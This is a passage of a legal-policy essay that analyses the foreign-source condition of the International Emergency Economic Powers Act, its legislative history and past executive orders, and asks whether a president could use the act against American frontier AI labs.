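# The Foreign-Source Condition in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and American AI Labs

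## The statute and the conditions a president must meet

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a 1977 United States law that lets a president restrict economic transactions during a national emergency. It is the main legal basis for American economic sanctions, and presidents have used it against foreign governments, such as those of Iran and North Korea, and against terrorists, drug traffickers and hackers. A president can use the act only against threats whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. This limit, the foreign-source condition, makes the act difficult to apply to artificial intelligence (AI) because American companies build the most capable AI systems. To restrict their work under IEEPA, a president would have to trace the danger to something abroad.

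The act descends from the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which gave the president control over commerce with wartime enemies. During the 1930s Congress extended the older law to peacetime emergencies and to transactions inside the country, and presidents used it for purposes as different as freezing foreign assets and discouraging gold hoarding. According to Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, a Congressional Research Service survey, congressional committees found in the 1970s that declared emergencies had been running without a break for over four decades, and Congress responded with two statutes. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 set a common procedure for declaring, renewing and ending emergencies. In 1977 Congress confined the 1917 law to wartime and, through IEEPA, gave presidents a narrower set of economic powers for peacetime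 emergencies.

### From threat to order

Section 1701(a) of the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (1977) sets the conditions a president must meet before using the powers listed in section 1702. There must be an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to "the national security, foreign policy ...". The threat must have "its source in whole or substantial part outside the United States", and the president must declare a national emergency with respect to it.

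Congress defined none of the act's important terms, including what makes a threat "unusual and extraordinary" and how large a "substantial part" must be. Section 1704 allows the president to define terms by regulation where necessary to exercise his powers under the act. The source condition plainly allows a threat to have some domestic causes, but the extent depends on the legislative history of 1977 and on later practice. The harm condition is easier to meet, because a threat to any one of national security, foreign policy or the economy is enough.

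The president declares the emergency under the National Emergencies Act. He issues a proclamation or, more often, an executive order that names the statutes he intends to use, sends it to Congress at once and publishes it in the Federal Register. No agency has to investigate the facts first. The Congressional Research Service, in *Legal Authority for the President to Impose Tariffs*, contrasted IEEPA on this point with the ordinary tariff statutes, which require an agency to investigate or make findings before the president acts.

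A president can complete this process with little text, as a recent order on the electricity grid shows. *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), issued on August 26, 2026 as Executive Order 14420, concerns foreign-made equipment for the high-voltage network. President Trump's two main reasons were that foreign-made transformers, inverters and similar machines might contain hidden digital access points that a foreign country could use remotely, and that a disruption of international trade could cut off equipment that American utilities depend on. He then made what is called a threat finding, a statement that the foreign supply of this equipment was a threat of the kind described in section 1701(a), and repeated the statutory words almost exactly. He asserted that foreign actors were already exploiting weaknesses in the grid, but he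 named no country and described no particular incident.

After the finding, the president can use the powers in section 1702. The broadest clause, (a)(1)(B), allows him to investigate, block, regulate, compel, void or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Other clauses cover foreign exchange, bank transfers that involve a foreign interest, and the import or export of currency and securities. The orders bind anyone subject to American jurisdiction, so they often apply to Americans, such as a bank that must freeze an account or a utility that may not install a foreign transformer. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Presidents usually delegate the daily work to an agency, most often the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC).

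The act does not allow a president to regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value, ordinary travel, most humanitarian donations, or, with some exceptions for export controls, the import and export of information and informational materials. A president may freeze property in any IEEPA emergency but may confiscate it only during armed hostilities or after a foreign attack on the United States.

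In February 2026 the Supreme Court added another limit, holding in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The ruling ended two sets of import duties, as the Congressional Research Service reported in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The decision concerned what a president may do under section 1702 and did not depend on whether the threats he had declared were foreign.

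Section 1701(b) allows a president to use these powers only to "deal with" the declared threat, and it requires a new declaration for any new threat. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the "deal with" requirement "a low bar" in *Vassiliades v. Blinken*.

The president must also consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using the powers, and must report to it immediately after using them. The report must explain why he believes the threat qualifies, including why he believes its source is foreign, and he must update it at least every six months. These requirements do not settle whether a court may examine his explanation.

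### Two foreign tests

IEEPA contains two separate requirements about foreignness that are easy to confuse. An order under section 1702(a)(1)(B) must satisfy both the foreign-source condition in section 1701(a), which applies to the threat, and the clause's own foreign-interest requirement, which applies to the property the order affects.

Both conditions appear in the grid order. In section 1, President Trump found that the threat came from foreign supply. In section 2, he prohibited new purchases and installations only if a foreign country or national has an interest in the property involved, and he specified that an interest in a contract to provide the equipment counts.

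Suppose an American utility bought a foreign transformer in 2015, paid for it in full and services it with its own staff. The transformer still falls within the threat the president described, because the manufacturer could have built hidden access into it. But the utility is the sole owner, and no foreigner has an obvious remaining interest in the transformer. An order to remove it would therefore meet the foreign-source condition but could well fail the foreign-interest requirement. Such a case could arise because the 2026 order lets the Secretary of Energy demand the replacement or removal of equipment that utilities installed before the order took effect. Government lawyers would presumably emphasize how broad the words "any interest" are and look for a remaining warranty, software license or remote service contract.

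An order can also fail when the property has a foreign interest but the threat is domestic. For example, a president could not use IEEPA to block a Canadian's warehouse in Texas in response to a purely domestic crime wave.

A federal appeals court has enforced the act's property requirement even where the foreign danger was real. OFAC had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency "mixer" that pools users' coins to hide who paid whom, on the ground that it helped North Korea and others launder money. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, describes the court's November 2024 decision that OFAC had exceeded its powers. Tornado Cash ran on immutable smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that nobody can alter. The judges concluded that such programs are not property because nobody can own them or keep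 others from using them (Greenberg Traurig, 2024). The sanctions on the programs therefore failed, and the court did not reach the question of whose interest was at stake.

### Renewal, termination and the number of emergencies

An emergency declaration ends automatically on its anniversary unless the president sends Congress a decision to continue it and publishes that decision in the Federal Register, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Economic Sanctions* (2026). The renewal notices are short, and Casey and colleagues report that some experts regard the yearly review as a formality. President Trump renewed the oldest IEEPA emergency in November 2025, 46 years after President Carter declared it in response to the seizure of American embassy staff in Iran.

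Some emergencies lapse, whether by choice or by oversight. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists what happened to each one. A 1995 emergency over Iranian oil technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. President Trump had declared an earlier emergency over the electricity grid in May 2020. President Biden suspended that order for 90 days in January 2021, and no president appears to have renewed or formally ended the emergency, so the 2026 order needed a new declaration.

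A president can end an emergency at any time by proclamation. Congress can end one by joint resolution, but the president can veto it, so ending an emergency the president wants to keep requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress use a concurrent resolution, which takes effect once both chambers pass it and does not go to the president. Congress substituted the joint resolution after the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* made that kind of legislative veto unconstitutional.

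Congress had never tried to end an IEEPA emergency before 2023. It made several attempts to end the tariff emergencies of 2025. The trade association ASA (2026) reported that the House voted 219 to 211 to overturn the IEEPA tariffs on Canada, with six Republicans in favor, and that the Senate passed three resolutions against similar emergencies. The House vote was nearly 70 votes short of the number needed to override a veto.

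The words "unusual and extraordinary" have not kept presidents from using IEEPA routinely. By September 2025, presidents had declared 77 national emergencies under the act, and 46 were still in force, according to the latest update of the Congressional Research Service survey by Casey and colleagues. Those figures were up from 69 and 39 in January 2024. President Trump has since declared at least three more emergencies, on Venezuelan oil revenue and on Cuba in January 2026 and on the grid in August, while his administration has ended those on Ethiopia and Hong Kong. IEEPA emergencies often last nearly a decade. The number of ongoing emergencies has climbed steadily since the mid-1980s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

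### American AI labs under a law about foreign threats

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, both in San Francisco, are examples. Labs train and run models using chips and data centers, which are called compute. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, so a thief who copies the weights gets most of what the lab paid for in training.

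In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order asking American AI labs to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticized the order for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Because the order is a request, it leaves open what a president could do if a company refused. IEEPA is an obvious statute to consider, since it lets a president act without a prior investigation and carries criminal penalties.

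The most capable models come from American companies, which build them in the United States. If the worry is that a lab's own model will do harm, the threat seems to originate in the United States, while section 1701(a) covers threats from abroad. The weights also belong to an American company, so the foreign-interest requirement is a separate obstacle. A president would have to find a foreign element outside the model itself, in overseas rivals or users, spies who might steal the weights, or the foreign chips and money the company depends on. None of the 91 declarations on the Brennan Center's list, which runs to June 2026, mentions an American AI company in its title. Any argument that such foreign links are enough has to rely on analogies to emergencies that presidents declared over other things.

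## What "source in whole or substantial part outside the United States" means

Congress added the foreign-source condition in 1977 because presidents had been using the Trading with the Enemy Act to manage the American economy. Congress didn't define the condition's words, so their meaning has to be inferred from the problem it was trying to solve and from how they fit with the rest of the 1977 act.

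### Domestic uses of the earlier act

Presidents stretched section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act. The original section gave the president control over foreign exchange, the export or hoarding of gold, and transfers of credit between the United States and other countries. It exempted transactions wholly within the United States.

In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt cited section 5(b) when he declared a national emergency and closed the banks to stop people from hoarding gold, although the country was at peace and the hoarders were Americans. Five days after he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers*, Congress passed emergency banking legislation that amended the 1917 act to give his response a legal basis. The legislation, which became law within eight hours of its introduction, retroactively approved the bank closure and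 extended section 5(b) to peacetime and domestic use.

That account of the bill's passage comes from *Trading with the Enemy Act* (House Report 95-459), the House Committee on International Relations' 1977 report on the bill that became IEEPA. The committee also described how later presidents stretched the law. In August 1941, Roosevelt ordered the Federal Reserve to restrict consumer credit to fight inflation. Section 5(b) covered transactions involving a "banking institution", so Roosevelt treated a shop that sold durable goods on credit as one. The committee thought he had probably exceeded his authority, but Congress ratified the controls that same year.

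Some later uses were more clearly foreign but had little connection to the emergency that supposedly justified them. In 1968 President Johnson used the emergency President Truman had declared in 1950 over the Korean War to restrict American companies' investment abroad. He wanted to reduce the balance-of-payments deficit, the gap between the money leaving the country and the money entering it. President Nixon declared a new emergency over the same deficit in 1971 and imposed a surcharge on imports, which government lawyers later defended in court under section 5(b). Bowman (1978), in *Presidential Emergency Powers Related to International Economic Transactions*, also counted Nixon's use of the National Guard during the 1970 postal strike, but the House committee left it out of its history of the section.

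Section 5(b) also became the main legal basis for American sanctions during the Cold War, as Casey and colleagues noted. In 1977 the embargoes of North Korea, Vietnam, Cambodia and Cuba still depended on Truman's 1950 declaration.

A House subcommittee held hearings on the problem between March and May 1977. Andreas Lowenfeld, a law professor at New York University, testified that the president's power was virtually unlimited as long as there was "at least some foreign connection in the property or transaction affected". So the old law did not require the emergency itself to have a foreign link. Harold Maier of Vanderbilt University told the subcommittee that Congress had turned section 5(b) into a general power to make law by repeatedly approving broad interpretations of it. The Carter administration accepted that the law needed reform. Its witness, C. Fred Bergsten of the Treasury, proposed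 the fresh declarations, automatic expiry and six-monthly reports that later became law, but none of his proposals concerned where a threat came from.

### What the drafters explained and left open

The House Committee on International Relations wrote that the bill gave the president no authority "to regulate purely domestic transactions or to respond to purely domestic circumstances". The first phrase corresponds to the foreign-interest requirement and the second to the foreign-source condition. The committee's examples of purely domestic transactions were Americans hoarding gold and American businesses extending consumer credit, which Roosevelt had targeted in 1933 and 1941. It gave no example of a purely domestic circumstance.

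The committee did not define "source" or "substantial part" either. Its section-by-section explanation quoted the bill's wording of the condition without explaining it. A Congressional Budget Office cost estimate, printed at the end of the committee's report, described the bill as redefining the president's powers to react to "external threats", but this summary leaves open how a court should classify a threat with causes both inside and outside the United States.

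The rest of the bill's passage did not clear this up. The full House committee made two changes to the bill during markup, moving a cutoff date for existing uses of section 5(b) and removing a clause about the news media. The Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs' *Amending the Trading with the Enemy Act* (1977) records a subcommittee hearing on September 8, and the Senate passed an amended version of the bill in October. President Carter signed the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-223* (1977) on December 28. It has the same foreign-source wording that the House committee had quoted in June and still does not define it.

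The House bill would have allowed Congress to veto any regulation under the act, including a definition, within 30 legislative days. The committee wanted Congress to have this power because of how Roosevelt had defined "banking institution". The final act omits the veto but keeps the president's authority to issue definitions. A president might try to use that authority to define "substantial part" as anything above, say, a tenth. Bowman saw no sign that Congress had withdrawn the power to define terms, which presidents had held since 1941. But the 1977 act allows only those definitions that are necessary "for the exercise of the authorities granted". The foreign-source condition determines whether the president has those authorities, so a court would have good reason to resist a definition that let him set the condition himself.

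The House committee described one situation in which a president could declare an emergency, and it counts against a strict foreign test. Congress periodically let the Export Administration Act expire, and presidents had used section 5(b) to keep export controls running in the meantime. The committee wrote that if this happened again, the president could use the new statute to continue the controls after declaring an emergency "as a result of such lapse". Such a lapse is a domestic event caused by Congress, so the example makes sense only if the committee was thinking of the foreign buyers who might obtain sensitive goods once the controls ended. On that view, a threat can have a foreign source even if the event that triggered it happened in Washington. The passage is weak evidence, however, because it appears in a discussion of how to phase out the old law, and the committee mentioned only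 the procedures of the National Emergencies Act without checking its example against the foreign-source condition.

A court might give this history little weight. In the 2026 tariff case, only Justice Jackson wrote that she would also consult the 1977 House and Senate reports to determine what Congress intended.

### "Source"

"Source" has at least three relevant meanings. The source of a threat could be where the hostile actor is, where the cause of the danger lies, or where the harm starts its journey to the United States. These places often coincide. When a foreign government fires a missile, for example, all three are abroad. But they can differ in cases of crime, computer attacks, disease and trade.

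The hostile-actor meaning suits most sanctions, which usually target a government or group, but it does not suit the whole statute. Congress included threats to the "economy of the United States", and an economic danger such as a collapse in a foreign currency may have no hostile actor behind it. The president's duty to report to Congress also suggests a wider meaning. Under section 204(b) of the 1977 act, he must describe the "circumstances" that require him to act and say why he believes "those circumstances" are a threat with a foreign source. He must also list "any foreign countries" that his actions concern, and the word "any" allows for an emergency in which there are none. Because "circumstances" covers more than hostile actors, a threat can probably have a source even when nobody intends the harm.

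If "source" means cause, the condition covers more, but its limit is harder to define. Bowman read it this way in the year after the act passed. She argued that the balance-of-payments deficits of the 1960s and 1970s could satisfy the new condition because forces outside the United States had caused them to a "substantial" degree. The wording makes this argument plausible, but almost every serious economic problem in a trading country has some foreign cause, and each cause has earlier causes. An American bank may fail because it made bad loans to a foreign company, and it may have made those loans because American supervision was lax. If a president can choose any of these causes as the source, there will nearly always be a foreign one to choose.

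The third meaning, the route by which harm arrives, is the least natural. A river's source is the spring where it begins, not a town it passes through downstream. But the route can be good evidence of the source. Contaminated food that arrives by ship, for example, was usually contaminated before it was loaded.

Section 1701(a) separates the source of a threat from what it is a threat "to". Every threat under the act has to endanger American interests, so a danger does not become domestic just because Americans would suffer all of the harm.

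### "In whole or substantial part"

A threat with both foreign and domestic sources can qualify, because the act requires only that the source be "in whole or substantial part" outside the United States. If Congress had wanted to exclude every threat with domestic causes, "in whole" would have been enough. The foreign part must still be substantial, but the act doesn't set a percentage or say how to measure it.

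"Substantial" can mean real, as opposed to trivial or imaginary, or it can mean large. A foreign contribution of a tenth might be substantial in the first, weaker sense but would be hard to call substantial in the second. The pairing with "whole" favors the second sense because it suggests comparing the foreign part with the entire threat. But a large part need not be the largest, so the phrase allows a threat to have one substantial part of its source in the United States and another abroad.

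Percentages also work badly when a danger needs two causes at once. Suppose an imported heater with a faulty switch starts a fire in an American warehouse, and the building burns down because its owner had turned off the sprinklers. The building would not have burned down without both the faulty heater and the disabled sprinklers, so it makes little sense to call the fire 50 percent foreign.

A court deciding such a case could ask whether the danger would exist without the foreign element. That test is easy to pass, and it would treat the heater as a source of the whole loss. A court could instead apply a harder test and ask whether the foreign element would be a serious danger even if everything at home were in order. The harder test fits the purpose of the condition fairly well, but the text does not clearly require it, because "unusual and extraordinary" describes the threat as a whole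 rather than its foreign part.

The choice of test matters because the act does not divide a threat into foreign and domestic parts. If a substantial part of the source is abroad, the whole threat qualifies, and the president can then argue that he may also deal with its domestic side as long as a foreign country or national has an interest in the property involved. A low threshold for "substantial" would therefore let him claim authority over threats that are mostly domestic.

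### "Outside the United States"

The words "outside the United States" refer to place, not nationality. Congress mentioned nationality explicitly in the foreign-interest requirement, which covers property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof" has an interest. An American who organizes attacks from another country can therefore be a foreign source. If a foreign citizen who has lived in Chicago for twenty years plans a crime there with no help from abroad, his citizenship alone does not make him one.

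The same distinction explains how Americans can be sanctioned. Boyle (2021) pointed out in *Checking the President's Sanctions Powers*, a Brennan Center study, that IEEPA does not limit who may face sanctions if the purpose is to address a threat that originates in substantial part overseas. Even an American citizen living in the United States can be a target, so a domestic target does not by itself show that the threat is domestic. Presidents at first directed their orders against foreign governments and later against foreign groups and individuals. Since a 2001 order on the Balkans, several have written orders that are not confined to foreigners, although the government has rarely designated American citizens.

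The 1977 act does not define "United States", though the boundary is mostly obvious. The older law defined it as the country together with "any place subject to the jurisdiction thereof". If courts used that definition as a guide, a danger that arose in Puerto Rico or Guam would be domestic.

### The broad and the strict reading

Together, these choices allow a broad or a strict reading of the whole phrase. Under the broad reading, a threat qualifies if a foreign actor, cause or channel contributes to it significantly. Under the strict reading, a large part of what causes the threat must be abroad, so a foreign factor that only carries or worsens a domestic problem would not be enough.

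The words "or substantial part" provide the best textual argument for the broad reading. Congress chose to include threats that were partly domestic and excluded only what the House Committee on International Relations called "purely domestic" circumstances. A problem with a significant foreign contribution is not purely domestic. The committee also wanted powers "sufficiently broad and flexible" for emergencies nobody could foresee. Bowman went further and doubted that Congress had changed much of substance, noting that President Carter called the act "largely procedural" when he signed it.

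The best argument for the strict reading begins with the word "source". Congress could have written that a threat must be connected with, or affected by, events abroad, but it chose a word that means origin. The rest of the act supports the strict reading, because the foreign-interest requirement already ensures some foreign connection in almost every IEEPA case. If a modest foreign link also satisfied the foreign-source condition, the condition would rarely add anything to the old rule that Lowenfeld had criticized. A supporter of the broad reading can reply that the two requirements apply to different things, and that even a weak source condition would protect foreign-owned property in a purely domestic crisis. That is true, but presidents would seldom have trouble finding a foreign cause to satisfy the weak condition.

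The history of the two emergency statutes also favors reading the condition strictly. The Brennan Center for Justice told the Supreme Court in the tariff litigation that Congress had passed the National Emergencies Act and IEEPA to restrain presidents, after a Senate committee counted more than 470 statutory provisions that gave them extraordinary powers in an emergency. It urged the justices to read the limits on those powers strictly, especially where a president would otherwise get around an ordinary statute. The Center was addressing tariffs and whether there was an emergency, not the source of the threat, but its reasoning would apply to any limit in the act.

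Neither reading fits every word. The broad reading is more convincing about quantity, since a part can be substantial without being the largest. The strict reading is more convincing about causation, because something that only passes along or aggravates a danger is not normally called its source. The most defensible interpretation probably combines them, allowing a foreign share of less than half if that share helps create the danger.

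### Three test cases

If a hacker in another country rents servers in Virginia and uses them to shut down American hospitals, the last leg of the attack is domestic and American companies own the equipment. Both readings still put a substantial part of the source abroad, because the hacker chose the targets and launched the attack there, and the servers were only tools. Only the route meaning of "source" puts it in Virginia, and that meaning gives an equally odd result in the opposite case. If a man in Ohio attacked the same hospitals through servers he had rented overseas, the source would be foreign, although he planned and carried out the crime at home. A president who cited those servers as the foreign source would need the broad reading, and would still have to show that they contributed something important, such as protection from American investigators.

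An American who acts on foreign orders is a closer case. Suppose an engineer in Texas sabotages a pipeline because a foreign intelligence service paid and instructed him to. The threat easily qualifies on the broad reading, and it should qualify on the strict reading too, because the plan began abroad and the engineer carried it out for someone else. His citizenship and address do not matter to the condition. To act against him under section 1702(a)(1)(B), the president would still need property with a foreign interest, and money that the service still controlled would probably qualify.

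The result changes as the foreign role shrinks. If the engineer had already decided to sabotage the pipeline and the foreign service only sent him money for better equipment, the threat would probably still meet the broad reading, but it is doubtful that it would meet the strict one. If he had only read a foreign website that praised sabotage, the threat would not meet the strict reading. In most circumstances it should not meet the broad reading either, because such an influence is hard to call substantial. Evidence about who first had the idea, and whether the plot would have gone ahead without help, would therefore matter more than proof that the two sides had been in contact.

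The hardest of the three is a domestic shortage that imports make worse. Suppose a fire at an American factory destroys 30 million doses of an antibiotic, and in the same month American hospitals discard 20 million imported doses that a foreign manufacturer contaminated. National reserves can cover a loss of up to 25 million doses, so the fire alone would have caused a shortage but the contaminated imports alone would not have. The imports account for 40 percent of the lost doses, so on the broad reading they are a substantial part of the source. On the strict reading, the shortage began with the fire and the imports only deepened it. If "source" means the location of an enemy, the case does not qualify because there is no hostile actor.

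The president's description of the threat could also decide whether it meets the foreign-source condition. If he declared an emergency over the shortage, the domestic fire would be a large part of the source. If he declared one over unsafe foreign medicine, almost the entire source would be abroad. But he could then use his powers only to "deal with" unsafe foreign medicine, so an order controlling the damaged American factory would be difficult to justify. That limit gives him a reason not to define the threat just to make its source foreign.

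### The Supreme Court's word "primarily"

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court described the condition in stricter terms than either reading. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a president who uses IEEPA must identify an unusual and extraordinary threat "originating primarily 'outside the United States.'" Only the last four words come from the statute. "Originating primarily" is the Chief Justice's paraphrase of "has its source in whole or substantial part".

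"Primarily" means mainly, but a threat can qualify under the statute when a substantial part of its source is abroad, even if a larger part is at home. If both losses in the antibiotic example doubled, the fire would destroy 60 million doses and the contamination would ruin 40 million. Each loss would then exceed the reserves, so the foreign contamination would cause a shortage by itself. The threat should satisfy both the broad reading and the strict one, but it would fail a test requiring the shortage to originate primarily abroad, because the imports account for only 40 percent of the lost doses.

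The paraphrase appears in Part I of the opinion, which Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined. With the Chief Justice, that makes six votes, so Part I is an opinion of the Court. Even so, the paraphrase does not bind other courts. A court's decision binds lower courts only on the points it had to resolve, and its other remarks, called dicta, can only persuade. The tariff ruling did not depend on where the threats came from, and the result would have been the same if the Chief Justice had copied the statute word for word.

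He also gave no reasons for the change. The sentence with "primarily" does not discuss what "substantial part" means, and it appears in Part I, which summarizes the facts and the law before the legal analysis. In the same few pages, the Supreme Court referred to illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China and to trade deficits as "two foreign threats", without examining how far American demand for drugs or imported goods contributed to either. The justices therefore probably did not mean to announce a new, stricter test in passing.

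A company that challenged an IEEPA order would still quote the sentence. Six justices recently joined this description of the condition, and "originating" supports the argument that a source is an origin and not just a contributing factor. Lower courts often take the Supreme Court's dicta seriously, though usually more so when the Court has explained its reasoning. The government would answer, more persuasively, that Congress wrote "substantial part", and that a judge who required a threat to be primarily foreign would be replacing the statute's words with a summary of them.

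## How presidents have traced partly domestic threats to a foreign source

Presidents write the threat findings, so in practice they have decided how much of a threat must come from abroad. Most IEEPA emergencies would satisfy even the strict reading, because they concern a foreign government or an armed group overseas. A smaller set of orders addresses partly domestic problems, such as an export law that Congress had let expire, weaknesses in American computers and power lines, and the decline of American manufacturing. In each case the president linked the domestic part of the problem to something abroad, but the links and the evidence presidents offered for them vary considerably.

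### Foreign access to American technology

The House committee predicted in 1977 that presidents might use the new law to keep export controls running when Congress let the export statute lapse, and presidents later did so repeatedly. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which allowed the Commerce Department to control exports of sensitive goods, lapsed on June 30, 1994. President Clinton declared an emergency, and five days later Congress extended the act, but only until August 20.

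Clinton signed *Continuation of Export Control Regulations* (White House, 1994), Executive Order 12924, on August 19. He found a threat in "the unrestricted access of foreign parties to U.S. goods, technology, and technical data", and in certain foreign boycotts, "in light of the expiration" of the 1979 act. He named no country, buyer or technology. The old controls were still in force when he signed, and the order took effect only as they ran out, so he could hardly have described an incident. He was predicting what foreigners would buy once American law stopped restricting them. In his message to Congress the same day, he wrote that the act's expiration had made the emergency powers necessary.

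President George W. Bush used almost the same words in *Continuation of Export Control Regulations* (White House, 2001). He signed it as Executive Order 13222 on August 17, 2001, three days before the act was due to expire again. Neither president repeated the statutory phrase about a source outside the United States. In a letter to the Speaker of the House, Bush wrote that potential adversaries might try to acquire sensitive technology and that other countries served as conduits for it, so some controls might have to cover even close allies. He added that the government had not let export controls lapse since 1949. Like Clinton, he gave no example of a harmful sale.

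The link to a foreign source is short in these orders, since the danger is that a foreigner will obtain an American product. The product is domestic, and so is the event that removed the controls, but the person who would misuse the product is abroad. That probably satisfies the strict reading. The sale is dangerous because of what the buyer would do afterwards, even though, as a critic could point out, nothing leaves the country unless an American company decides to sell it.

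Some of the controls that the two presidents preserved have a weaker foreign element. One set prohibited Americans from complying with certain foreign boycotts of friendly countries, so the harm came from Americans acting on a foreign request. Another limited exports of scarce materials to protect the domestic economy from "the serious economic impact of foreign demand", which can come from customers with no hostile purpose.

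Bush promised to end the emergency when Congress passed a new export statute. President Trump extended the emergency into its seventeenth year in *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (White House, 2017), and Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. President Biden still renewed the emergency in *Notice on the Continuation Of The National Emergency* (White House, 2022), relying on a few sanctions provisions of the 1979 act that remained in effect. By then American law again restricted foreign access to sensitive technology, so the threat Bush had described in 2001 had largely gone.

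### Foreign attacks on American computers

President Obama made the foreign-source condition part of the definition of the threat in *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (White House, 2015), Executive Order 13694 of April 1, 2015. He declared an emergency over malicious computer activity "originating from, or directed by persons located," wholly or substantially abroad. Because an attack with no substantial foreign source falls outside the emergency, a challenger has little to dispute about the finding as a whole. Disputes would instead concern individual cases, where the Treasury has to decide whether a particular attack came from abroad.

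Obama's definition covers a hacker who rents servers in Virginia, because he directs the attack from another country. It might also cover someone in Ohio who attacks through servers overseas, if "originating from" refers to where the traffic came from. Obama did not say whether he meant the phrase that way. For the people directing an attack, the test is their location, not their citizenship.

Obama found that the attacks were growing in "prevalence and severity", but he cited no particular attack, country or amount of damage. The accompanying fact sheet, *Executive Order Blocking the Property of Certain Persons* (White House, 2015), lists no incidents either, but it explains that the government wanted to target attackers whom its existing powers might not reach.

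The sanctions could apply to "any person" whom the Treasury found responsible for such an attack or for giving it material support. An American who knowingly supplied a foreign hacker with money or equipment could be a target, although the government would still have needed a foreign interest in the property it froze. Obama expected some targets to have constitutional rights, and wrote that people with a "constitutional presence" in the United States would get no advance notice because they could move their money instantly.

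In January 2025, President Biden's *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025) added ransomware and other conduct to the grounds for sanctions but kept the words "any person". On June 6, 2025, President Trump's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (White House, 2025) changed the phrase to "any foreign person" in the two clauses that set out the grounds. The administration wanted to prevent "misuse against domestic political opponents", according to its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025).

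Trump did not change Obama's threat finding. The source of the threat had always been foreign, but for ten years that did not prevent Americans from being targeted. A president then chose to protect them, and a later president could remove that protection with another order.

The 2015 finding has also supported measures that Obama did not mention. A White House (2025) document on the emergency lists four later orders that relied on it, including part of President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden did not declare a new emergency for that part. He treated the 2015 finding, which was about hacking and did not mention AI, as broad enough to cover foreigners who might rent American compute. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

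### Foreign equipment in American networks

Executive Order 13873, issued on May 15, 2019, treated Americans' own purchases as part of the threat. President Trump found that foreign adversaries were exploiting weaknesses in information and communications technology, the hardware, software and services that process and carry data. He also found that the "unrestricted acquisition or use in the United States" of technology from suppliers under those adversaries' control made this easier, "with potentially catastrophic effects". He declared this second finding to be the threat. Read literally, it describes something that American companies and consumers were doing at home.

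The foreign source is the adversary who could exploit the equipment after an American installs it. Trump mentioned foreign adversaries throughout the finding, though he did not repeat the statute's words about a foreign source. He defined them as foreign governments or persons that had engaged in a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct harmful to American security. The danger depends on the American's choice to buy the equipment as well as the adversary's choice to exploit it. Even so, a person who builds or exploits a hidden weakness is a more natural "source" than a customer who knows nothing about it.

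In the order, Trump named no adversary, company or incident. He told the Director of National Intelligence to deliver an initial threat assessment within 40 days and the Secretary of Homeland Security to deliver another within 80 days, both too late to support the finding. The order's lack of detail does not prove that he had little evidence, though, because he told both officials to "continue" their work, which suggests that the government already had intelligence it did not publish.

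The White House followed the same model in the grid order of August 26, 2026 (Executive Order 14421 in the Federal Register, but 14420 on the White House's website). Trump replaced "unrestricted" with "minimal restrictions" and this time included the foreign-source words. He also described the threat more broadly than in the 2019 finding, extending it from adversaries' products to the "foreign supply" of grid equipment in general. He offered no evidence of hidden access beyond stating that the equipment "might have" it.

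The other danger he described, a loss of supply, could result from disruptions in trade "or other causes" and need not involve an enemy. If a friendly country's only transformer factory burned down, American utilities could face the same shortage. The prohibition is narrower than the finding and applies only to equipment connected with certain foreign countries, mainly those under American arms embargoes or sanctions and those whose conduct the Secretary of Energy considers detrimental to American security or foreign policy.

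In the grid order, Trump wrote that the growth of manufacturing, data centers, AI and defense production had made Americans more dependent on electricity and had "magnified the consequences" of an attack or a supply disruption. This growth is mostly domestic, but it did not have to satisfy the foreign-source condition, because it affects what the threat endangers, not where the threat comes from. A president may count domestic developments when judging how serious a foreign threat is, as long as something else satisfies the foreign-source condition.

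### American money in foreign technology

President Biden separated the foreign threat from the American contribution to it in *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (White House, 2023), Executive Order 14105 of August 9, 2023. He found that the threat was "advancement by countries of concern in sensitive technologies and products" that mattered to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and that it had its source in whole or substantial part abroad. He added that "certain United States investments risk exacerbating" it. The only country of concern was China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and the technologies were semiconductors, quantum computing and AI.

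Biden's order on American investment has a fuller explanation than the orders on cyberattacks and equipment. He described governments that removed the barriers between civilian and military industry and diverted foreign technology to their armed forces. He argued that American investors gave companies in these countries managerial help, business contacts, prestige and easier access to further financing, as well as money. He did not give the amount of American investment or name a company that had benefited. He also wrote cautiously that these countries were exploiting American investments "or have the ability to" do so. He asked for data on investment trends only in later reports.

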